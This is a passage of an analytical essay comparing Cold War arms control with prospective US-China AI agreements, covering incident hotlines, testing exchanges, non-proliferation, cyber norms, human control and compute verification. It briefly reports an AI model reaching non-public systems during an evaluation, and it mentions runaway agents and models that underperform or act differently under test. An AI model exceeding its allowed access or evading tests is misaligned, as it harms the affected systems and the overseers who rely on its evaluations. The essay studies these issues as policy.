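| | United States | Soviet Union | Limited in 1972? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers for land-based long-range missiles | 1,054 | About 1,618 | Yes |
| Launchers for submarine missiles, at most | 710 | 950 | Yes |
| Long-range bombers | About three times as many | Fewer | No |
| MIRVs | Deployed | Not yet tested | No |
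| Missile defence | Better technology | A working system around Moscow | Yes, equally |

The 1972 SALT I agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, while the United States kept its advantages in bombers and in missiles with several independently targeted warheads (MIRVs). The United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads that year. Senator Henry Jackson objected to the unequal launcher numbers and persuaded Congress to ask that any future treaty give the United States limits no lower than the Soviet ones. His rule was easier to explain to voters, but it made it harder to trade an advantage in one type of weapon for an advantage in another.

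#### Trading away missile defence

An American technological lead seems to have produced leverage mainly on missile defence. In June 1967, Johnson and McNamara tried to convince the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that defences would only push each side to build more offensive missiles. Kosygin found it strange to be asked to give up defending his country. On 24 June 1968, the Senate voted to keep funding for an American anti-ballistic missile system. Three days later, Gromyko, by then foreign minister, announced that Moscow was ready to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive weapons.

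Nixon's officials liked to cite this sequence as proof that Congress had to fund weapons if it wanted to bargain them away. But the Soviet leadership probably didn't change its mind in three days, and it had been discussing possible talks with Washington for more than a year. The Soviet position in the talks is better evidence that the American weapons program gave the United States bargaining power. By 1970, Soviet negotiators were pressing for an agreement on ABM systems alone, and the Americans refused to sign one without a freeze on offensive missiles. In May 1971, the two governments announced that they would work on both together. So the United States got a halt to Soviet launcher construction partly by agreeing to limit a technology in which it was ahead.

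The United States gave up less in the 1972 SALT agreements than it seemed to. The Senate had saved Nixon's anti-ballistic missile (ABM) programme by a single vote in 1969, and Congress was unlikely to pay for a national system. The United States finished only one site, in North Dakota, and began closing it within months of it becoming fully operational in 1975. The freeze on missile launchers also had little effect on American plans, because the United States didn't intend to build more in the next five years, while the Soviets were adding them quickly. A lead was useful in bargaining when the leading side could trade away something it might not have kept anyway.

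Both governments checked compliance with satellites and other equipment outside the other's territory, and promised not to interfere with these systems. This avoided the dispute that had blocked the Baruch Plan and the comprehensive test ban. Silos and the large radars needed for missile defence took years to build and were visible from above. The negotiators chose limits that they could verify, which is partly why they left MIRVs unrestricted.

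A lead does not seem to be necessary for serious talks. Washington sought agreements in 1946 and 1964, when it was ahead, but SALT I, negotiated at near-parity, was the first of these efforts to limit strategic arsenals. Near-parity may even have been why Nixon wanted a deal, since he had less chance than Kennedy or Johnson of winning a race to build more weapons.

### Arms control as competition

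The historian John Maurer offers an explanation that fits some of these awkward facts. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, he uses the ABM Treaty to show how a single negotiation could pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once. His 2022 book, *Competitive Arms Control*, concentrates on advantage and asks how Nixon, who wanted nuclear advantage over the Soviet Union, became one of the most successful arms controllers of the Cold War. Maurer argues that Nixon, Kissinger and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, used SALT to steer competition towards areas where the United States was stronger.

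On this view, MIRVs were left out deliberately. The Soviet Union could add missiles faster, while the United States was better at accuracy, electronics and quiet submarines. Freezing the number of launchers but leaving their quality mostly unrestricted shifted the competition from quantity to technology, where the United States was ahead. A leading side can therefore be keen on an agreement and still refuse to give up its lead. Bessent's view that strength makes America willing to talk would then be compatible with the view that leading sides don't bind themselves.

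*Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter on Paul Nitze, who represented the Defense Department at SALT, gives a less flattering account of the same people. It argues that Nixon and Kissinger wanted an agreement before the 1972 election and didn't care about its details. Each account may be right about different officials. Laird's position fits a strategy of competition well, while Nixon, who wanted a deal before the election, could have accepted terms that others had designed for competitive reasons.

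Kissinger's regret is also a reason not to overstate how deliberately the US used SALT to move the competition towards MIRVs. If that was his plan, he badly misjudged how soon the Soviets would follow and how well their large missiles would suit the new weapon. The American advantage in accuracy and submarines lasted longer. Choosing where to compete works only if the leading side can tell which of its leads will last.

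Public statements are a poor guide to such plans. According to LSE's *The Double Game*, the historian James Cameron found that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon all hid their true beliefs about nuclear weapons behind strategic language. McNamara's remark about Western strength may have been partly a performance, and Bessent's may be too. Washington's proposals in the AI talks will be better evidence than its explanations of them. If Maurer's account applies, American negotiators are likely to be most eager to limit what China does well, such as releasing powerful open-weight models, and least eager to limit the closed models that American companies keep for themselves.

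### How far the comparison goes

| Case | Leverage | Refusal | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | The monopoly got Moscow to talks but won no concessions that mattered | Moscow refused inspection first, and Washington refused disarmament first | None, and no agreement |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | A large lead made the risk of cheating acceptable to Washington | Moscow refused more than two or three inspections a year, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing underground | Not needed for a narrow ban |
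| MIRVs, 1968–1975 | Washington didn't use its lead to get a ban | Each side proposed a ban that suited itself | An equal cap came after the Soviets had tested MIRVs |
| SALT I, 1972 | Washington traded limits on missile defence for a halt to new Soviet launchers | Both kept the right to improve their missiles | Rough overall equality helped |

Four cases can't settle how a lead affects negotiation in general. They involve the same two governments, and they aren't independent. MIRVs and SALT I were part of the same negotiation, and engineers used the underground tests allowed by the 1963 treaty to work on the warheads that complicated the talks in 1970. All four cases are also famous. Proposals that one side dropped before any meeting are harder to find, and they might show more often that a lead prevents talks.

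Other changes besides parity may have contributed to SALT I. Satellite photography became available in the 1960s, just as the Soviet Union was catching up, and let each side count the other's silos without inspectors. It is hard to separate the effect of this from that of parity. Stalin had also died, Moscow and Beijing had become enemies, and the Vietnam War had made new weapons programmes unpopular in Congress. The 1964 freeze proposal comes closest to a controlled comparison, but it covered more than the 1972 agreement and came with different demands for verification.

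AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. The SALT negotiators could accept limits of 1,054 American silos and 1,618 Soviet ones because each side could count the other's. Satellites cannot count copies of an AI model, and two models of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do. Missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) are a closer parallel than silos, because the warheads were hidden inside a missile that looked the same from outside. But countries had to test MIRVs in flight, where the other side could observe them, whereas a company can test a model inside its own data centre.

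Brezhnev and Nixon could accept unequal numbers of weapons because each could be sure of striking back after an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. Two nearly equal countries might therefore still each fear what a small lead would allow the other to do. They also note that private companies develop most AI, while governments owned the nuclear programmes and could decide for themselves what to trade.

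AI is also developing faster than nuclear weapons did. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic test and about five to match the first American MIRV test, while estimates of America's lead in AI range from weeks to months. The test ban took almost five years to negotiate, and SALT I took two and a half. If AI talks took that long, the models officials had in mind at the start would be several generations old by the time they signed an agreement.

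## Which AI risks can rivals address while one of them is ahead?

Rivals have often agreed to warn each other and to keep dangerous technology from spreading to others while one of them was clearly ahead. The United States had far more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union when they set up their hotline in 1963, and still did when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Limits on what the rivals themselves may build are much harder to agree on, because each side needs proof that the other is complying.

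Most of the present US-China agenda is of the easier kind. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classes the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and leave the balance of power alone. Such steps are cheap, but they don't cost the two sides the same:

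| Agenda item | Closest precedent | Cost to the leading side | Cost to the trailing side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident warnings | Hotline and accident agreements, 1963–1972 | Admitting failures in its most advanced models | Admitting failures, and perhaps which chips it uses |
| Exchange of testing practice | American sharing of nuclear locks | Some know-how | Showing where its models are weak |
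| Keeping models from non-state actors | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Little, since its best models are closed | Fewer open-weight releases, which win it users abroad |
| Cyberattacks | Obama-Xi agreement, 2015 | Restraint in using its best hacking tools | Giving up a cheap way to catch up |
| Human control of military decisions | Lima promise, 2024 | Some speed in battle | Some speed, which it may need more |
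| Capability limits | Missile limits, 1972 | Part or all of its lead | Its chance of catching up, if the limit is a freeze |

### Incident warnings

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his telegrams through Western Union. He later recalled that the embassy could only pray the messenger would not "stop to chat on the way with some girl" (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The United States proposed a direct line on 12 December. According to the arms control scholar Steven Miller, Moscow announced its acceptance on 5 April 1963, and the two governments signed an agreement that June, the first break in a long stalemate. During the same months, they could not agree on how many inspections a year a full nuclear test ban would need.

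The hotline required no inspectors and revealed nothing about either side's weapons, so the American lead hardly affected it. The timing suggests that fear led to it. The United States had been ahead for 17 years without such a line, then got one within eight months of the crisis.

The agreement on nuclear accidents, signed on 30 September 1971, required each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The government that owned the weapon also had to do everything it could to make the weapon harmless. The hotline itself had carried no obligation to use it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the agreement has no time limit and designates the hotline for urgent messages.

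It covered weapons but not power stations. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce the accident for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radioactivity. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Most AI incidents will begin in civilian companies, as Chernobyl began in a civilian plant, but they will not release radioactivity that a neighbouring country could detect.

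The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, cut across each other's paths and practised attacks on each other. According to FAS, under the agreement the navies gave three to five days' notice of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft, passed information about incidents through their naval attachés, and met every year to review them. Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were also improving in those years, so the agreement may not account for the whole drop.

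The agreement also had limits. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, the Soviet navy tried to obstruct American and Japanese ships searching for the wreck, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, which uses American records of the negotiation, finds that each government mostly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited its own strategy. On that reading, the agreement changed how the navies competed but did little to ease the tension between them.

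#### Why Beijing doesn't pick up

The United States and China already have several crisis lines, including one between their presidents, set up in 1998, and one between their defence ministries, set up in 2008. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, they also signed a maritime agreement in 1998 that borrowed many provisions from the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, though the Americans avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War.

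Chinese leaders have often ignored these lines during crises, and *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists examples. In 1999, Jiang Zemin refused President Bill Clinton's call for several days after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance aircraft collided. In February 2023, Beijing refused a call from the American defence secretary about a Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down.

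Part of the reason is the difference in power. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland cite, argues that Washington and Beijing aren't militarily balanced as Washington and Moscow were, so China can't risk being as open about managing a crisis. Many Chinese officials also think that crisis lines embolden the stronger side. If an American captain knows that a phone call can smooth over a collision, he may sail closer to the Chinese coast. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues from the American side that the 1972 US-Soviet model suited two navies that both sailed all over the world.

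This is some of the best evidence that a lead can stop even a simple measure from working. The lead is only part of the explanation, because Freeman and McFarland also blame a hierarchy in which no junior official dares to talk to foreigners before the leaders have decided what to say. China did take one call in autumn 2020, when its generals feared that Trump was about to attack before the election. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, used the defence line to tell them that no attack was coming.

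Beijing seems to answer Washington's calls when it thinks it is in danger, and to ignore them when it wants Washington to worry. If so, an AI channel might work better than the military lines. China wants to stop American patrols, so it has a reason to leave them risky, but it gains nothing from letting a runaway American model loose in Chinese networks. If a Chinese military system malfunctioned near Taiwan, though, Beijing would probably not answer, just as it didn't take the balloon call.

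### What the AI channel still lacks

The September texts promise a channel for AI incidents without describing it. Older agreements filled in more of the details, although none filled in all of them:

| | Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Incidents at sea, 1972 | AI channel, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What calls for a message | A possible detonation that could create a risk of war | Dangerous encounters between ships or aircraft | A "serious" incident, not defined |
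| Who handles it | Hotline operators, for urgent messages | Naval attachés | Not announced |
| How fast | Immediately | Three to five days ahead for planned actions | No deadline |
| What happens next | The owner makes the weapon harmless | The navies review it each year | No stated duty |

EconoTimes describes a June 2026 incident that shows how hard it is to set a threshold for reporting "serious" AI incidents. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. Chinese officials would surely want to know about such an incident, but Washington would have to report it only if "serious" covers access the developer hadn't intended as well as serious harm.

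The 1971 agreement named the outcome both sides feared most, and an AI version could do the same by covering any incident that might make the other country think it was under attack. Officials could then discuss the Australian case at a regular meeting instead of through the channel, as the two navies did with smaller collisions. That seems better than one broad threshold, which would either bring too many minor reports or let each government decide what to omit.

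**Staff.** It isn't obvious who should answer. Several parts of the Chinese government deal with AI. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry's arms control department has AI in its portfolio. In Washington, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies share responsibility for it. But China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so neither country's arms control officials are in charge of it. Trade negotiators don't normally work night shifts.

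In 1987, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up permanent Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose duty officers exchange written notices. Under a 1988 agreement, reproduced on an FAS page, the two governments give each other advance notice of missile launches through these centers. Written messages might suit Beijing too. Ruhl has suggested a text line with a button for confirming receipt. Freeman and McFarland think this would let a junior Chinese officer acknowledge a warning without appearing to negotiate.

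The 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice of a launch. If an AI system attacked a government's nuclear command network, Baptista and Chen's experts think that government might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. A government can't report an accident it doesn't know about, so the deadline for reporting it would have to run from when the government learns of it. The slowest step, the company's report to its government, would then have no deadline unless domestic law set one.

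Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a military hotline on which one side could tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message. The warning is more believable if the sender also shares information the other side can use to stop the AI agents, such as the addresses they are working from or the flaw they are exploiting. A duty to shut down the agents and share whatever helps to block them would be the equivalent of a duty to make a bomb harmless. An American company might object to this because the details that help to stop an attack also show how its model found a way in.

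Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a much smaller first step, "selective sharing", in which the two sides begin by discussing incidents that are already public. He was speaking at a Washington event covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Ruhl would go further and have each country announce its largest training runs in advance, as the superpowers announced missile launches. The leading side would give up more under that arrangement, since its rival could use the dates to estimate roughly when to expect its next model.

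*Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines and catastrophic risk, finds that existing hotlines may fail in a cyberattack or a nuclear war, and that the evidence on whether hotlines work at all is very uncertain. If a hotline for AI incidents ran over the same networks as the AI agents it was meant to warn about, those agents could disrupt it.

### Exchange of testing practice

The closest precedent for sharing AI safety methods is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting its weapons with these devices in the early 1960s. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have something similar, since a rogue Soviet officer was a danger to Americans too. In December 1962 the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of it.

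Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) why the United States shared such technology with some countries and withheld it from others. When China asked for help with its own locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American warhead design. After 2001 the United States paid to better protect Pakistan's weapons but again withheld its most advanced locks. It worked much more closely with Russian laboratories on securing nuclear material.

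Ding's explanation is based largely on complexity. One country can share the idea for a simple safety device with another in a speech. A complicated device has to fit the weapon it protects, and transferring it takes long and trusting contact between experts from both countries. The locks were this kind of device by the 1990s, when they were built deep into the warhead.

These cases count against the view that a lead makes sharing safe. The United States was further ahead of China in the 1990s than it had been of the Soviet Union in 1962, yet it shared less with China. Its decisions depended more on what the technology would reveal than on the size of its lead.

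At the event in Washington, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that AI safety exchanges could improve safety without binding either side. As possible topics, he mentioned ways to test for loss of control, to catch models that behave differently once they recognise a test, and to build sandboxes, the closed computing environments in which developers run models they don't trust.

One way to sort these subjects is by how useful the information would be to a developer who cared nothing for safety. A better sandbox would help him little. A set of questions that measures whether a model can design a pathogen would be quite useful, because he could train a model on it. A test of hacking ability may contain working attacks. Methods for making models follow instructions are the hardest to classify. Researchers worried about safety did much of the early work on training models from human feedback,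 which later made chatbots good enough to sell.

Even the nuclear locks had a military benefit, because a government that trusts its locks can move weapons closer to the front and keep more of them ready to fire. McNaughton's listeners could reasonably have objected that he was helping the Soviet army do that, but the locks didn't increase the number or power of Soviet bombs.

It is safer for governments to share their AI testing methods than the contents of their tests. American officials could explain how many attempts they give a model, which tools it can use and how they check for deliberate underperformance, without revealing the questions. China would also give something up if its officials described their own results, because Washington would learn which dangerous skills Chinese models still lack.

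### Keeping powerful models from non-state actors

Bessent's first stated aim, in May, was to keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union had a similar aim, to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to other governments. On 24 August 1967, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam, the two countries presented identical drafts of a Non-Proliferation Treaty, with only the article on inspections left blank. Under the finished treaty, which opened for signature in July 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and countries that have them promise not to pass them on.

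The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't require either superpower to give up any warheads, only to make a vague promise to negotiate about disarmament. The side that was behind had as much reason to sign as the side that was ahead, because a new nuclear power would have weakened them both. To get the treaty, Washington gave up a plan for a NATO fleet with shared nuclear missiles, which Moscow opposed because it might have given West Germans a say in the use of nuclear weapons.

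The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating after the signing. In August 1977, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed the preparations, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. The United States and China might use an incident channel in the same way, to warn each other about a third party, such as a criminal group that had got hold of a dangerous model.

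This is the strongest precedent for talks that don't depend on who is ahead, but an AI agreement would be harder to keep. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, and the amount stolen limits how many bombs a thief can build. A published AI model can be copied repeatedly, and nobody can take the copies back. Controls would therefore have to apply before release, using tests to determine which models are too dangerous to publish.

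Such a rule would fall mainly on China, whose companies have built their following abroad by giving good models away. Beijing would give up influence in the countries it has just recruited into its own AI organisation, and those countries might well see a Chinese-American agreement on who may have which models as a cartel. China made a similar argument against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it denounced as collusion between the superpowers and didn't join until 1992.

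Beijing's view appears to be shifting. China's commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list, and say the purpose is to keep AI from escaping control or spreading improperly, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Export controls also protect an industry from competitors, so Beijing's motives may be mixed, as Washington's are.

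The American lead can also give both countries time to prepare for new risks, a benefit Bessent hasn't mentioned. American companies usually learn what a new level of capability makes possible some months before a Chinese open-weight model reaches it. If they discover that models at that level can break into hospital systems, both countries have those months to repair the systems. But China benefits only if Washington warns it, which means describing what the best American models can do.

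### Cyberattacks

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to help its own companies. The promise left both governments free to spy on each other for military and political purposes, and neither intended to stop.

The American security company FireEye tracked 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China, and reported in June 2016 that their successful break-ins had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese officers for economic spying, and Xi had started to reorganise his armed forces and clamp down on soldiers who hacked for private profit. Another security company, CrowdStrike, detected attempts to hack American technology and drug companies within a day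 of the agreement's announcement.

FireEye could count only the break-ins it found. China moved much of the work from the army to its civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful, so part of the improvement may have been better concealment. In 2018 American officials said publicly that China was breaking its promise, and that December prosecutors charged two men with hacking dozens of companies on behalf of Chinese intelligence. Beijing denied the accusations. The agreement had no procedure for settling such a dispute, and a cybercrime hotline that the two governments set up in 2016 didn't settle it.

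Washington got the 2015 agreement largely by letting China know, in the weeks before Xi's state visit, that it was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies, which would have spoiled the visit. A lead in hacking had little to do with it. The United States also gave up nothing, because it said it didn't do what it was asking China to stop. A ban on distillation would be similarly one-sided. The 2015 agreement suggests that pressure could get Beijing to sign such a ban, and that Washington would then spend years arguing over whether China was keeping it.

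For the AI talks, Washington has suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information to prevent attacks, according to a source in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Companies can see attacks that governments can't, because the owner of a closed model has a record of the requests hackers send to it. Companies have no such record when hackers run open-weight models on their own machines.

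A ban on attacking certain targets may be easier to keep than a ban on attacking for a certain purpose. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Baptista and Chen report that Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems on its own, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has endorsed these ideas. Investigators can see which system an attacker hit, while under the 2015 agreement they had to show the attacker's motive. They would still struggle to prove that an AI agent had acted without orders, and they might not know whether a government, a criminal or a malfunction had caused the attack.

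Sisson's rule would currently restrict the United States more, because it has the better hacking models. The rule would also give more protection to the country with more to lose from an attack on its power stations and banks, and each government can argue that its own country has more to lose.

### Human control of military decisions

In Lima, Biden and Xi promised that humans would control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts from both countries had prepared for this promise in five years of unofficial talks, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Lawder and Chiacu quote Bessent as saying that the broader understanding he reported from Shenzhen has nothing to do with competition over AI. His claim is nearly right for nuclear weapons but less so for drones.

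Inspectors can read published doctrine, see whether a command post has a crew, and watch an exercise in which an officer has to give the order. But they can't check the software, because a drone under a pilot's control looks the same from outside as one that chooses its own targets, and a technician can switch it from one mode to the other after the inspectors leave. A drone that keeps attacking after someone jams its radio link is probably acting on its own, but that evidence is only available once a war has started.

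Checking how much control a human really has is just as hard. An officer with four seconds to approve a target the computer picked is involved in the decision, but he may approve everything. Jiang therefore wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different arrangements.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons can hold without much verification because each leader has his own reason to keep it. Few rulers want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, and neither government would want a program to decide whether a reported attack is real. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm.

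The side that fears a first strike would probably find it hardest to keep a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders worried that accurate American missiles could kill them before they could respond, so they built a system called Perimeter that could pass on the order to retaliate if they were dead. Its designers considered making it fully automatic but left the last step to a few officers in a bunker. China, with about 600 warheads, might feel similar pressure if it believed American AI could find its mobile missiles. A wider American lead could then make the promise harder for Beijing to keep, even though Washington gives up almost nothing by keeping it.

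Speed matters more with non-nuclear weapons, and both armed forces hope that AI will make them faster. A system that must shoot down dozens of incoming missiles can't wait for a person to approve each shot. Any agreement on non-nuclear weapons would need exceptions for defence, and each side would be tempted to describe its weapons as defensive.

### Capability limits

A government can tolerate some cheating on most of the measures above, but it will want proof that its rival is complying with a capability limit, because undetected cheating there could put the rival permanently ahead.

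James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, told the Brookings audience that arms control was not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He said the two countries see the risks differently and negotiators lack the data they would need. Trump's opposition to strict rules is a more immediate obstacle. But even if both governments wanted an agreement, they would have trouble checking whether the other was complying.

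Most proposals start from computing power, because chips are physical objects and training a large model takes a great many of them. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer usually gets perhaps 40% of that in practice. In a month, one chip then manages about 10^21 operations. A limit on training can be translated into the number of chips that would break it:

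| Limit on one training run | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month | Electricity, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 operations | 100,000 | 140 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |

A site drawing 140 megawatts is as hard to hide as a steelworks, while one drawing 1.4 megawatts could be part of an ordinary office park. A high limit is therefore easy to check from outside, but it allows very powerful models. A low limit restrains more, but checking it requires inspectors or devices on site.

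The 2025 draft treaty against premature superintelligence would set a low limit on training, banning runs above 10^24 operations. It would also require owners to register any group of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, so that inspectors could monitor them. Someone secretly running 16 H100s, the largest group exempt from registration, would need about five years of nonstop training to reach the limit.

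Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could begin with the records of the few factories that make the most advanced ones. They could also have each chip answer signals from servers at known locations. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives a thousandth of a second after the server sends its signal proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 to catch smugglers, would require some kind of location check on exported chips. A treaty could use the same method.

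They would then have to find out what the chips are doing, without seeing a company's models or its customers' data. Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six ways to do this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices that inspectors attach to the chips. Such a device could, for instance, record the traffic between chips, because training a large model usually requires thousands of them to exchange data constantly. The other three depend on people, such as employees who can safely report a violation. Because the methods are largely independent, a government that cheated would have to defeat several at once. James Petrie and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious device, a secure processor inside the chip's casing that could itself enforce the rules the parties had agreed on.

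Baker and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have yet to build some of this technology or test it against a determined opponent. A government trying to defeat it would have far more time and money than an ordinary hacker, and would have the devices in its own buildings. Training also looks increasingly like serving customers, because developers now improve models by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks, which uses chips in much the same way.

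A register that starts today also has to account for chips that people have already sold, resold or smuggled. EconoTimes relays a report that at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached Chinese companies through one network. At $30,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, enough to reach even the higher limit within two weeks. China's own chip factories would need monitoring too, and Beijing regards their output as a matter of national security.

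The number of operations used in training is also becoming a poorer measure of what a model can do. The Alibaba model that matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index used about a hundredth of the training computation, so a limit that stopped Grok 4 would have allowed the Alibaba model. As methods improved, negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would make it harder to check each time, or else restrict research itself. Inspectors could not rely on devices to verify restrictions on research, because a small group of researchers can work out new methods on a whiteboard.

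The American lead also makes a treaty harder to verify, because American companies design most of the chips that would need monitoring. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "back doors" in a chip it was selling there. Nvidia denied there were any. If Beijing suspects a chip made for ordinary sale, it is unlikely to trust an American monitoring device inside one, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese device. Engineers from both countries could design the devices together and let each side take samples apart. This work would not restrict either country's AI development and would reveal little about its models, so the two governments could begin it while the United States is still ahead.

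## Does the lead explain when US-China AI talks started and stopped?

At best, the American lead partly explains the timing of the talks. The United States was ahead in AI from November 2023 to December 2026, but its officials held AI talks with China in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. The change of government in Washington explains the gap better than the lead does. Officials attributed the return to talks in 2026 to alarm over Claude Mythos, and an already scheduled summit gave both governments an occasion to act. This alarm is hard to separate from the lead because the same American model increased both.

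### Three periods compared

| | November 2023 to end of 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American lead | Wide, then narrowing | Tiny on Arena in February, still months on harder tests | Wider in April with Mythos, somewhat smaller by summer |
| Relations | A thaw after crises over Taiwan and a balloon | Tariffs above 100%, then a truce in the autumn | Truce, three summits and a fourth due |
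| AI alarms | Warnings that followed ChatGPT | More accidents, no single shock | Mythos, then runaway agents in the summer |
| Official AI talks | Yes | None | Yes |

The explanations predict the following for each period:

| Explanation | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lead makes talks possible | Talks | Harder talks, as DeepSeek closed in | Talks, as Mythos widened the gap |
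| A leading side has least reason to bind itself | No limits | Limits a little likelier | No limits |
| Parity brings agreements | No limits | Limits a little likelier | No limits |
| Shared danger matters more than rank | Talks | No talks without a new scare | Talks |
| Politics decides | Talks during the thaw | No talks during a trade war | Talks during the truce |

Bessent's explanation does well in this comparison, but so do shared danger and politics. The two explanations about limits are harder to judge, since neither government offered the other a capability limit in any of these years. DeepSeek's near-tie on Arena in early 2025 didn't bring limits any closer, but it was brief and on only one website, so it is weak evidence against the parity explanation. Events within each period, and what the people involved have said about them, can help separate the other three explanations.

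### Why Geneva had no second round

After the Geneva talks, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese readout, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, they agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks at a suitable time. That round still hadn't happened when Biden left office in January 2025, although the United States was clearly ahead in AI throughout those months.

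Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned the conversation to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan told the newspaper that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

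Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames a mismatch between the Americans, who brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese, who brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This contrast may be slightly too simple, since Watson lists China's science and industry ministries among the participants. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, puts more of the blame on preparation. In the Brookings podcast, he calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the outcome.

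These accounts are all American, and only Hass clearly faults both governments. They fit Bessent's view of China's motives, but they also suggest that the US, the side in the lead, was more eager to talk. Sullivan thought Xi and Wang sincerely wanted to cooperate on AI but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

The accounts explain the disappointing Geneva talks better than they explain why the second round never took place. The American election is a likely reason it didn't. By late August the election was ten weeks away and Biden wasn't running, so Beijing had little to gain from starting technical work with officials who would soon leave.

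The one-sentence promise on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate, according to Sullivan's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China would be seen to differ with Moscow if it agreed. AI diplomacy therefore continued until Lima, though without a second meeting like the one in Geneva, and one of the main obstacles was unrelated to who was ahead in AI.

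### Why there were no talks in 2025

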